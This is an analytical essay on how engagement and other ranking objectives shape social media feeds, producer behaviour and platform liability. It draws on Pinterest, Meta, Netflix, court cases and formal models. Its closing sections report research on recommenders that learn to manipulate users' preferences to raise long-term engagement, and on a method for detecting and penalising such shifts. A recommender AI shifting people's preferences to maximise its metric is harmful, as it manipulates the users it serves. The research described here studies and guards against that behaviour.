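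From 2021 the final stage used a determinantal point process, a statistical method that favours sets of items that are both relevant and different from one another, as sysdesign-wiki's *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home Feed* (2026) explains. It puts relevance scores on the diagonal of a matrix and similarities elsewhere, and prefers sets for which the determinant is large. For two pins,

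determinant = relevance of the first × relevance of the second − similarity²

Two nearly identical sofas, each with a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity to each other of 0.8, score 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.8² = 0.17. One of the sofas and a less relevant lamp, with a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity to the sofa of 0.1, score 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1² = 0.53, so the feed shows the sofa and the lamp.

The engineers justified variety by saying that repetition shortens visits and makes people less likely to come back. Visit length and return visits are also engagement measures, on a longer timescale. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2026) makes return visits an explicit aim. It describes linking each save to the person's later return to the saved pin, then using those links to rank related pins by how likely they were to bring people back. Pinterest's active users rose by 0.1%. People returned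 more often to aesthetically pleasing topics, so a system that rewards return visits will presumably show more of them, without anyone having to decide that it should. This is the clearest sign in Pinterest's own research of a metric favouring one kind of content.

### What practitioners know from other platforms

The workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper had 18 participants, including staff from Pinterest's competitors. The work wasn't independent of Pinterest. Two of the paper's ten authors worked there, and the Integrity Institute's *Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* says the work was "developed in cooperation with Pinterest". Still, the authors separate what participants said from what the public can check.

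They found the strongest support for the claim that engagement ranking keeps people on a platform, which is awkward for Ready. In 2020, users moved to roughly chronological feeds spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. Twitter users kept on a chronological feed long term saw about 38% fewer posts a day. A company that only removed engagement from its ranking could expect losses of this size.

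Adding quality terms to an engagement formula reduces use far less. After a month, users in Facebook's long-term group, whose feeds were ranked with fewer quality terms, saw only about 0.4% more posts than other users. That group's later decline, and the recovery in YouTube's watch time after it demoted tabloid videos, suggest that ranking for quality increases use in the long run. But these are only two cases, and both companies had reason to remember them. In another case, by contrast, Facebook reduced visits by demoting posts that were "bad for the world".

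The evidence that surveys improve content is reasonably good. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. Cunningham and colleagues claim in a section heading that surveys help retention, but they write in that section that they know of no "clear public evidence" for it. Several platforms had told them that predicted survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but not for every survey.

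Well-being is even harder to measure. In Pinterest's *The Inspired Internet Pledge*, Ready said that emotional well-being "has to be a real, measurable result", but practitioners have rarely managed to measure such a result. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its "meaningful social interactions" change and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. Large ranking changes typically shift measures of well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, although these tests can't detect harm that spreads between users.

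Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the use of such surveys for recommendations "far from pervasive". Both may be true, because platforms that send staff to a workshop on such signals are probably the ones that use them.

### Meta's survey experiments

Meta has since supplied some of the missing evidence. Its *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how engineers asked people how well a video matched their interests, then added the predicted answer to the ranking formula. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.8%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, so Meta did not have to sacrifice engagement in the short term. Meta says that retention also improved, but gives no figure.

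A second Meta team asked a different question: how likely are you to return to the platform to see more posts like this? Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and trained a model to predict p, the chance of a positive answer. They then adjusted the existing score:

- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus;
- if p is below 0.38, subtract a penalty proportional to 0.38 − p;
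- otherwise, change nothing.

Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026, so the true gain could have been close to zero. Reports of bad content fell by about 1.4% and "not interested" clicks by 2.6%. The researchers acknowledge that two weeks can't establish long-run value.

In their comparison of survey questions, knowing someone's answer about returning raised the accuracy of predictions about whether they would return the next day from 78% to 83%. Knowing whether they thought a video was worth their time brought no detectable improvement. A company that selects survey questions by how well they predict retention would keep the first question and drop the second, although the second is closer to what Ready says he cares about.

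### Trials that no platform controlled

Researchers can use a browser extension to rerank a feed without the company's help. Piccardi and colleagues did this on X in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) and changed people's feelings about the opposing political party, but the trial lasted only ten days.

In a much longer trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to their normal Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or to one of five alternatives, for up to six months around the 2024 election. Two promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of those also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties, and a fourth replaced them with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties.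 The fifth added news from credible sources.

Across all five alternatives, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, enough to undo roughly two and a half years of the average American increase. The wider polarization index fell by only 0.027 standard deviations, and just three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly. If none of the alternatives had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one statistically significant result. But the effects of all five were in the same direction, and the earlier trial on X found something similar, so the effect is probably real and small.

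Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms can't assume they have already found the best trade-off between business and social benefit, and X apparently hadn't, at least on desktop computers. The extension didn't work on phones, where most people use social media, and time spent on a desktop isn't the same as retention.

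Users also reported slightly worse experiences. The feeds with added news and challenged stereotypes accounted for most of that decline, so a feed that is better for politics may be less pleasant to read. The simulated ranking of tweets by stated preference gave readers what they wanted but removed tweets from their political opponents. Different signals other than engagement can therefore change a feed in different ways, and someone still has to choose among them.

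### Coming back as a measure of value

Pinterest's defenders could argue that return visits, though a form of engagement, are a much better kind. A person can spend an hour looking at car crashes without wanting to, but coming back next month takes a new decision, made after the disappointment has had time to register. Facebook's experiment with fewer quality terms supports this, since the terms with the biggest effect were those against clickbait and ad-filled pages.

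The reply works best against content that people soon regret, and less well against habit, because people who check an app compulsively or in response to notifications also count as retained. Retention also doesn't measure harm to people other than the user, and Meta's result on "worth your time" suggests that, at least from one day to the next, returning and finding something worthwhile are different things.

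Tom Cunningham argues in *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) that platform leaders already care most about long-run retention, usually measured by daily users, and would give up a substantial amount of engagement for it. On this view, Ready's rivals share his goal but disagree with him about which signals predict retention, or can't wait as long for the results.

### What the choice cost Pinterest

Ready's decision to turn off social features for users under 16, though not a ranking change, is the best evidence that he would accept a visible loss. Fortune (2025) reports that the share price fell 26% as investors predicted that young people would lose interest. But young people kept using Pinterest, and by the third quarter of 2026, Generation Z made up 57% of the audience and monthly users had reached 661 million, up 10% in a year, according to Sostav's *Выручка Pinterest выросла на 12%* (2026)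 ("Pinterest's revenue grew by 12%"). MarketBeat's *Pinterest Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* had counted twelve consecutive quarters of record users by June, starting in the third quarter of 2023.

Pinterest's quarterly net income fell to $21.5 million from $92.1 million, although revenue rose 11.8% to $1.173 billion, according to RTTNews' *Pinterest Inc. Reveals Drop In Q3 Bottom Line* (2026). Revenue also missed the company's forecast. finanzen.at's *Pinterest* (2026) attributes part of the weakness to European import rules that led foreign sellers to cut their advertising, a cause unrelated to ranking. The growth in users can't be credited to ranking either, since nobody knows how Pinterest would have grown with a different formula.

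Pinterest was also unusually well placed to make this choice. MarketBeat reports that more than half of its searches are commercial, so a user who saves a picture of a sofa gives advertisers valuable information in a second. A video site earns more from ads the longer people watch, so a metric that shortened visits would cost it more than it would cost Pinterest. Facebook users who argue about immigration aren't planning a purchase, and there may be no equivalent of the save button for them.

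Pinterest shows that a platform can keep growing for at least three years while its executives choose among engagement signals and add surveys and quality labels. Executives may have more freedom than they admit, because practitioners told Cunningham and colleagues that no one can reliably find the weights that maximise long-term retention. Where several formulas look equally good for the business, leaders can pick the one whose content they prefer. It's less clear whether they could keep a formula that lost users year after year, since Pinterest has had record audiences.

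## How producers adapt to what is ranked highly

Pinterest's ranking system, like every other recommender, can only select from content that people have already made. A new formula reorders that content overnight, but what is available to rank changes only as producers adapt.

Some producers have described adapting to what is ranked highly. YouTube creators made longer videos after 2012, and BuzzFeed and several European political parties told Facebook that its ranking pushed them toward divisive posts. These accounts don't show how far the adaptation would go if every producer did it, or whether users would end up better or worse off. Researchers have tried to answer these questions with formal models, because the usual field experiments reveal much more about users than about producers.

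### A contest between quality and tricks

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, describe a contest in which each producer makes one item and decides how much quality and how many tricks to put into it. Quality, such as careful fact-checking, takes effort and benefits users. Tricks, such as a sensational headline or an insult, annoy them. Both raise engagement, but tricks raise it more cheaply. In the simplest version, with q for quality and g for tricks,

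engagement = q + g

producer's cost = q + γg

user's benefit = q − g/t + α

Here γ is the cost of a unit of tricks (at least 0 and less than 1), t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the value the user gets from an item made with no effort.

The producers all choose what to make at the same time, and then a user arrives. The platform discards any item that would leave the user worse off than doing something else, and shows the remaining item with the highest engagement. That item's producer earns 1 and the others earn nothing, but all the producers have already paid the cost of production.

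A producer who wants more engagement adds tricks first, because they cost less than quality. Too many tricks would make the user leave, so beyond some point the producer has to add enough quality to make up for the annoyance. The items worth making are therefore those whose net benefit to the user is exactly zero, and among them, items with more tricks also have more quality.

No producer can safely settle on one point on the line, since a rival who knew it could go slightly higher and win. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour, producers choose at random. Let F(g) be the chance that a given rival uses no more than g tricks, and C(g) the cost of an item with g tricks and just enough quality. With P producers, an item has to beat P − 1 rivals to win a prize of 1, so

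F(g)^(P − 1) = C(g)

until the cost reaches 1. The chance of winning always equals the cost, and producers break even on average.

Suppose there are two producers, t is 1, α is 0 and a unit of tricks costs 0.25. One unit of tricks then cancels one unit of quality, so each producer puts in equal amounts, x, of quality and tricks. The item costs 1.25x, and the formula gives F(x) = 1.25x, so x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.8. A producer who picks 0.4 spends 0.5 and wins half the time. A producer who used no tricks would need 0.8 units of quality to get the same engagement, and would spend 0.8 for the same chance of winning, losing 0.3 on average.

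The user sees the item with the higher x, which averages two-thirds of the maximum. The table repeats the calculation for other costs and a platform that can rank by quality directly.

| Platform ranks by | Cost of a unit of tricks | Average quality shown | Average tricks shown | Engagement | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 0 |
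| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Quality | Any of these | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Quality falls as tricks become more expensive, because competition makes producers spend everything they can expect to win, and whatever they spend on tricks is no longer available for quality. Immorlica and colleagues infer that a platform might improve quality by publishing its formula, as Twitter did in 2023, because producers would no longer waste effort finding out what works. But the extra quality comes with just as many extra tricks, and users' benefit stays at zero, as the last column of the table shows.

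Ranking by engagement can be worse for users than choosing at random. If an item made without effort is worth 0.5 to the user and tricks take no effort to add, random selection gives producers no reason to put in effort or add tricks, so the user gets 0.5. When the platform ranks by engagement, producers add tricks until the user gets nothing.

Ranking by engagement produces the most engagement in the table, but it may not when users differ widely in their tolerance for tricks. Each producer then aims at one group, can win only a small share of users, and so invests little in quality. With enough such groups, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement. The platform couldn't discover this by testing both rankings on its existing items, because ranking by engagement always produces more engagement when the items are fixed.

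Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between quality and tricks in tweet ratings from 1,730 people, collected by the team that audited Twitter's feed. They measured tricks by the tweet author's anger and quality by the number of likes. The correlation was positive but small (0.13) in the ranked feed, and close to zero for non-political tweets in the chronological feed. However, likes are a doubtful measure of quality because they are a form of engagement that anger may attract directly. The same correlation could appear even if angry tweets were no better made than calm ones.

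The way a platform divides its rewards also affects what producers make. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) models producers who compete only on quality for shares of a fixed reward. With three producers, a total reward of 1, and a cost equal to the quality produced, the paper's formulas give the best item an average quality of 0.6 if it takes the whole reward and 0.45 if the top two split it. The average over all three items is 0.33 either way, so giving the whole reward to the winner makes the best item better but the other two worse on average.

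### Exposure as pay

The platform in *Clickbait vs. Quality* ranks by engagement without considering how producers will respond. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, study a platform that fully accounts for that response. It earns money from advertisements, while producers work for an audience, which may bring them sponsors or simply satisfaction. An item's quality is its producer's ability multiplied by effort. Each viewer values only one category of content and gives something up whenever she attends to anything, including an advertisement. The platform can use her attention to sell advertising or to reward a producer with exposure.

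The platform's best plan includes showing people things they would rather not see. A bigger audience makes a producer work harder, which improves the item for the viewers who do want it, and those viewers will then put up with more advertising. Chen and colleagues call this an attention subsidy. The platform takes the attention first from less interested viewers in the producer's own category and, for the most capable producers, also from viewers with no interest in the category.

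The platform's plan also creates an "attention cliff," where each producer gets either a substantial audience or none. The platform does this because a producer with a tiny audience would have little reason to try, and the resulting work wouldn't be worth anyone's attention.

Small categories suffer most. In the simplest version, where the platform knows everyone's abilities and tastes, the least able producer it will show has an ability of

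cost of attention ÷ (producer's reward from reaching the whole category × average value viewers place on quality)

If the reward grows with the square root of the audience, a category with a quarter as many viewers offers half the reward, and a producer there has to be twice as able to be worth showing. When the platform can't observe abilities and tastes directly, the required ability rises further, and an entire category can disappear even though the platform has no opinion about its subject.

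If the platform can pay producers as well as promote their videos, then under fairly mild conditions it rewards weaker producers with exposure alone and the strongest with both exposure and cash, because the strongest already have such large audiences that more exposure would be an inefficient reward. When advertising becomes more profitable, the platform relies more on cash and shows fewer videos to people who don't want them.

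### Where the models differ from real platforms

In both models of platform ranking, producers can change how hard they work but not their subject. Chen and colleagues permanently assign each producer to one category, and Immorlica and colleagues don't include categories. The models can therefore explain why a newspaper's headlines get worse, or why makers of niche videos give up. They are less useful for explaining why a photographer switches to Reels, although a party that switches from policy to insults could count as using more tricks.

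Both models also assume that someone can recognise bad content in time. In Chen and colleagues' model, the platform observes quality directly, and in Immorlica and colleagues' model, users know before watching whether an item will disappoint. The viewer who searched YouTube for a boxing match in 2011 found out only after clicking. If users can't detect a trick in advance, a producer doesn't need to add quality to compensate for it, so tricks and quality may no longer be linked.

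Real producers also learn by trial and error, and an equilibrium describes only where they might eventually settle. Users act strategically too. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata surveyed 100 people for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2026), and 32 said they had deliberately engaged with a post, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw.

### Why tests on users miss the response

In an ordinary A/B test, producers still make one version of each post for both groups of users. If a share s of users gets the new ranking, a producer can expect

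audience = (1 − s) × audience under the old ranking + s × audience under the new ranking

The invented figures below are for a producer deciding whether to write calm posts or angry ones.

| | Views of a calm post | Views of an angry post |
|---|---|---|
| Old ranking for everyone | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| New ranking for 1% of users | 99,800 | 90,300 |
| New ranking for everyone | 80,000 | 120,000 |

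Angry posts do better than calm ones only when more than 20% of users have the new ranking, so the producer keeps writing calm posts during the test. The company therefore learns how people respond to a feed chosen from mostly calm posts, but soon after launch the feed will be chosen from mostly angry ones.

Even if some producers responded early, both groups of users could see their new posts, so the comparison would cancel out much of the effect. A company could randomise producers instead, changing how it ranks some producers' posts for every user and then watching what those producers make. But producers compete for the same places in the feed, so boosting one group harms the other. Changing the ranking for whole countries avoids that problem but leaves very few cases to compare.

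### The 2020 election experiments

Meta's experiments with academics around the 2020 American election have this limit. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported two of them in *Science* in 2023. The first put some consenting users on a chronological feed for three months and left others on the usual ranking, with more than 23,000 participants on Facebook and more than 21,000 on Instagram. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the apps, and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content, and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

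The second experiment, with about 23,000 Facebook users, removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds. Those users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on partisan news less often. They also knew less about current events. Neither experiment detected an effect on polarization or other political attitudes.

In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected, also in *Science*, that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to limit misinformation. Because the comparison group had that altered feed, the study could have made Facebook's ordinary ranking look better at holding back untrustworthy news than it was. Guess and colleagues stood by their results, replying that they had tested the ranking as it operated during those months and had warned readers that a different algorithm or period might give different results.

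The objection matters most for the finding on untrustworthy sources. It also makes the results on attitudes harder to apply to ordinary times, though nobody has shown that those results would have changed.

Neither side's argument concerns producers. Even if all 23,000 people in the Facebook study had switched to a chronological feed, they would have been about one in 10,000 of Facebook's American users, too few for any campaign to rewrite its posts for them. The reshare experiment shows what happens when a few people stop seeing posts that publishers and parties wrote partly to attract reshares. Removing reshares for everyone would also have removed the incentive to write posts that way.

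### A bedtime reminder that changed the feed

In 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform accidentally showed how a small intervention can alter what a recommender promotes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses the platform's week-long campaign to discourage late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one.

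Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, against 2% of the second. Late-night use in the first group rose 15% during the campaign, and total use rose 2%. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

The researchers think the recommender had been showing some people less celebrity material than they would have liked. Because it rarely offered them any, it had little data showing that they enjoyed it. The reminders supplied that data, and the system adjusted. Over the next eight weeks, gaming videos made up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations in the campaign group than in the other group, while the share for cars was 1.8% smaller and the share for books 2.4% smaller. The categories that gained tended to be ones the system already showed to people who liked celebrity content.

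This explanation is plausible but not certain. The figures imply that a single reminder, usually under 30 seconds long, nearly doubled late-night viewing during the campaign among people who received it because of the boost. That is a remarkably large effect. People who stay up later may also get a different mix of videos because of the hour.

Luo and colleagues didn't report how producers responded, and producers probably had little to respond to. Users in the campaign group received about 7% more gaming videos over the eight weeks, but they were only a tenth of all users, so a typical maker of gaming videos would have gained less than 1% in exposure. Had the platform run the campaign for everyone, producers might have noticed the gain and could have moved toward gaming because of a public-health message that nobody intended to influence content.

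The recommender also learns from all users together, so the campaign may have altered the comparison group's feeds too. Luo and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as lower bounds.

### Better recommendations at Netflix

In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), all of whom worked for Netflix, measured which titles gain when the service's recommendations improve. They ran an experiment that followed more than 8.5 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other got every improvement Netflix released during the period.

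The improved system recommended the most popular 5% of titles less often. Moderately popular titles gained most of those recommendations, and the less popular half of the catalogue was almost unaffected. The researchers' explanation is that a recommender suggests hits when it has too little data to match people with anything else. Better software can do more with the same data, but the least popular titles still provide too little data or have too few potential viewers.

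Viewing also became less concentrated on a few titles, though the change was smaller than for recommendations. Aridor and colleagues measured concentration as the sum of the titles' squared shares, which is higher when a few titles dominate. It fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Subscribers watched for 0.37% longer and played 1.2% more distinct titles. On average, the titles they chose suited them about as well as before.

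Netflix made the changes to get people to engage more with its recommendations, and viewing shifted toward moderately popular titles as a side effect. This is a clear example of a ranking objective changing what people watch without anyone choosing which titles to favour.

Aridor and colleagues suggest that moderately popular titles will become better investments as recommenders improve. The experiment didn't test this prediction, because both groups had the same catalogue and 60 days is too short to commission and release most series. Netflix's catalogue would also adapt differently from those of YouTube or TikTok. Netflix executives decide what to license and commission, and they can look up how many people watched each title. On an open platform, millions of producers decide separately, and most can see only how their own work did and what seems to be working for others.

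## Who set the aims: executives, competitors, users or the ranking systems

Producers make more of whatever a platform's ranking rewards, so responsibility for what they make depends partly on who decided what to reward. Whistleblowers and plaintiffs say executives chose the metrics and kept them after learning of the harm they caused. Meta says a company that holds back loses its users to rivals. Platform companies also say they gave users what their behaviour showed they wanted. Some writers on the risks of AI argue that optimisation can produce an outcome nobody chose.

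### What executives knew

The case against the executives is that they chose a metric, learned from their staff what pursuing it was doing, and carried on because a remedy would have lowered it. This argument holds even if they never wanted angry posts or sleepless teenagers. Zuckerberg's refusal in 2020 to launch a wider fix for reshares that would materially lower Facebook's meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric closely fits this description.

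Plaintiffs have found similar evidence about compulsive use. Duffy's *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show* describes a plan from autumn 2018 for a public audit with outside experts, which never took place. The Facebook researchers who proposed it suspected that features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications about likes encouraged "frequent, automatic, undesired behaviors". Some employees worried that one candidate for the audit, the former Google ethicist Tristan Harris, might recommend changes that product teams wouldn't accept. In a related document about publicity, teams were told to consider a possible loss of engagement.

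The proposed audit shows that staff had asked the question by 2018 and expected resistance to some of the answers, but it never happened, so it can't show that executives knew of a harm. A Meta spokesperson told Duffy that the company did other research, which led to parental controls and safer default settings for teenagers. In May 2019 the company published a survey of 20,000 users, which found that about 3% of Americans on Facebook felt a lack of control over their use and had trouble with sleep, work or relationships because of it. Of today's 240 million American users, 3% would be about seven million people.

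On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case where Goodrow had testified. The plaintiff, known in court as Kaley, had also used Instagram since she was nine. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and another $3 million in punitive damages. The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, which would make Meta's share of the $6 million total $4.2 million and YouTube's $1.8 million.

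Jurors decided that both companies knew their platforms were dangerous, or likely to be, when minors used them, and failed to give adequate warning. Before adding punitive damages, they also had to find malice, oppression or fraud. Ten of the twelve jurors agreed, one more than the law required.

The verdict supports the whistleblowers on what the companies knew, but it has little bearing on whether their metrics changed what the platforms carried. Section 230, a federal law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers built their case on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, and the court told jurors to disregard the posts and videos she had seen. The jury therefore considered whether the companies had knowingly built products that were hard to put down. Judge Carolyn Kuhl relied on the same distinction between design and content when she refused to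 overturn the verdict in June, writing that substantial evidence showed harm from Instagram's design independent of its content, according to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*.

The companies' defence was mostly about Kaley. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube said it was more like television than social media, and that she had watched its Shorts for about a minute a day on average. That figure excludes the rest of YouTube, which she had been using for years before Shorts existed. Someone could still accept all the jury's findings about what the companies knew and doubt that they had harmed Kaley, though she had to show only that the platforms were a "substantial factor" in her harm.

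An appeal court may reverse the verdict. Meta filed its notice of appeal in July and Google said YouTube would appeal too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta argues that the lawsuit gets around both Section 230 and the First Amendment. In November 2025, it had already challenged California's restrictions on personalised feeds in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). If a company defends its feed as its own speech, it will find it harder to argue elsewhere that the feed merely reflects what users do.

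### Rivals and the price of restraint

Competition with TikTok explains Reels well, but it is a weaker explanation for which metric each platform chose. In the 2010s YouTube maximised watch time, Facebook counted comments and Pinterest favoured saves, although all three sold advertisements to many of the same companies.

Meta now makes the broader claim that no platform can restrain itself alone. It made this claim while settling a lawsuit that a large group of American states had brought in 2023, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to drive compulsive use by children and of hiding the risks. The trial began on August 18, 2026. Arturo Béjar, a whistleblower and former Meta employee, testified that the company was obsessed with increasing user numbers and that its internal studies found harmful experiences among young users at much higher rates than it admitted publicly. NPR's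 *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the two sides announced a settlement eight days into the trial and that the judge approved it within hours. Meta denied the states' allegations.

Several of the settlement's terms depend on what Meta's rivals do. The table takes its limits from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and its payments from Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026).

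| Term | Meta alone | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit for under-18s | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Default overnight block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Meta's payment over ten years | About $12.7 billion | About $18 billion |

Only a parent can lift the daily time limit or the overnight block. The time limit covers Facebook and Instagram together but excludes direct messages. Teenagers can also choose a feed that Meta's recommenders don't personalise, and parents can make that feed compulsory. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies.

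The attorney general puts the settlement total at "up to $17 billion", about $1 billion less than Meta does, and neither document explains the difference. Meta says that most of the terms must stay in place for ten years, while *YouTube refuses to join Meta settlement on teen harms* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the restrictions on teenagers' use last five years, or ten if YouTube and TikTok join. Both could be right if those restrictions are among the exceptions to the ten-year requirement.

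The last $5.3 billion is due only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and each pays a matching sum. Meta explained that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". This is plausible, because when an economist paid people to use Meta's apps less, they spent more of the freed time on YouTube than on any other app. But most of them were presumably adults, and paying them could have had a different effect from imposing a limit on teenagers.

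Competition excuses a company's conduct only if the company would have accepted a restraint that its rivals shared. Otherwise, it would have acted the same way without rivals. The settlement comes close to offering a shared restraint, because Meta agreed to pay more and accept tighter limits if the others joined. That looks like a sincere preference for shared restraint, but Meta would also have risked little by agreeing if it expected them to refuse.

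YouTube refused to join Meta's multistate child safety settlement. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, told CNN in September that YouTube had invested in young people's safety "for a very long time" and was "a very different platform" from Meta's, according to Yeni Şafak's *YouTube CEO rejects Meta's multistate child safety settlement*. He pointed to controls that let parents limit teenagers' time on Shorts. The refusal doesn't prove that YouTube would reject every shared limit, because this settlement came with a payment of more than $5 billion over a lawsuit against another company. But it weakens any claim by YouTube that competitors prevent it from restraining itself. California's attorney general has warned that states may sue both YouTube and TikTok if they don't join.

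Some critics think arguments about rivals miss the point because advertising gives all these companies the same aim. Katharina Kopp, in the Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), describes young people's attention as the inventory that Meta sells, so a design that holds their attention is the business "working as intended". EPIC, a privacy group, notes that nearly a third of the settlement money isn't guaranteed. The guaranteed part is about $1.3 billion a year, while Meta made a profit of around $16 billion in a single recent quarter.

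Kopp is right that the settlement does not change Meta's aims, because none of the terms Meta or the attorney general lists changes the metric Meta uses to judge its ranking. But a time limit makes that metric matter less, because once a teenager has used up two hours, better ranking cannot add another minute that day. Meta can still rank for whatever it likes within those two hours. Kopp's argument about advertising is weaker than it seems, since Pinterest also depends on advertising and has still been able to rank by saves.

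### What behaviour says about wants

Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury that Meta was focused on maximising "value" to users, and there is a respectable argument for this. Nobody has to open Instagram, and when companies moved people to roughly chronological feeds, those people came back less often for months or years. An executive who overrides such behaviour replaces users' choices with his own taste. People who complain about a feed in a survey but open it ten times a day may just be giving the answer that sounds better.

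Mosseri weakened that argument in the same trial. He distinguished clinical addiction from "problematic use", which he defined as "using something more than you feel good about". If such use is common, time spent on an app overstates how much people want to be there.

Field experiments give some idea of how common it is. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid some people to use social media less for a time and gave others a tool for limiting their own future use. The first group kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media use is habit-forming. The second group used the tool to cut down substantially, though they could have cut down without it. Using a model fitted to these results, the economists attributed 31% of social media use to problems of self-control. The figure depends on the model, but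 if it is about right, the companies' account holds for about two-thirds of the time people spend on social media.

Behaviour can also mislead because people may use a platform only because others do. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that students, on average, wanted to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram on their own, but would have paid for everyone, including themselves, to leave together. A student who opens Instagram every day because her friends are there is making a sensible choice, and her visits count toward Meta's metrics just as they would if she were glad the app existed.

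Both studies take people's wants as given and examine how well their behaviour reflects them. If the recommender changes what people want, the companies' defence has a deeper problem, because clicks would partly be evidence of what the system had shown people earlier.

### Russell's claim about predictable users

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system built to maximise clicks will change its users as well as look for items they like to click, because people whose clicks are easy to predict will supply more of them. Russell thinks that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, and that the system therefore pushes users toward the extremes. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences and attributes it to very simple software that nobody had instructed to cause it.

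An invented example shows when this would happen. Suppose a moderate user clicks on 10% of ordinary items and only 6% of partisan ones. Each partisan item has a 2% chance of turning her into a committed partisan, who would click on 20% of partisan items. A system that considers only the next click shows her ordinary items, because 10% is more than 6%. Now suppose the system counts all her clicks over the next n items. Showing her one partisan item costs 0.04 expected clicks now, and the possible conversion is worth

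0.02 × (0.20 − 0.10) × n = 0.002n

later clicks. The partisan item pays for itself once n is greater than 20, which an active user might reach in a few minutes.

Russell's claim therefore depends on how far ahead a system optimizes. The published systems of the time mostly predicted a response to one item at a time, as YouTube did when it ranked by expected watch time per impression. Such a system can still push people toward extremes as a side effect if extreme items get the most clicks. But its objective doesn't reward giving up a click now to change somebody. YouTube's newer ranking function counts the satisfaction expected after a click, so Russell's condition is closer to being met now than it was when he wrote.

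The way companies select changes could also give a ranking system the foresight it lacks. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike simulated learners that optimized only for immediate results. When an outer process repeatedly kept the best performers, it could favour learners that altered their own future inputs. The launch loop is such a process. A company that keeps whichever ranking brings users back most often may end up with one that works by changing those users, without any engineer knowing. Short A/B tests limit this danger because they mostly miss slow changes in users.

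### Evidence from simulated and real users

The closest test of Russell's idea is *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Russell and colleagues. They simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they saw, and trained recommenders to maximise long-term engagement. The recommenders learned to move the users toward preferences that were easier to satisfy.

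Carroll and colleagues also looked for a way to detect manipulative preference shifts before launch. They trained a model on past interactions to forecast how preferences would change under a recommender that nobody had yet deployed. They then penalised recommenders whose forecast changes strayed too far from "safe shifts", such as the changes people would go through if the system didn't interfere. The penalised recommenders avoided the manipulative shifts and still produced engagement.

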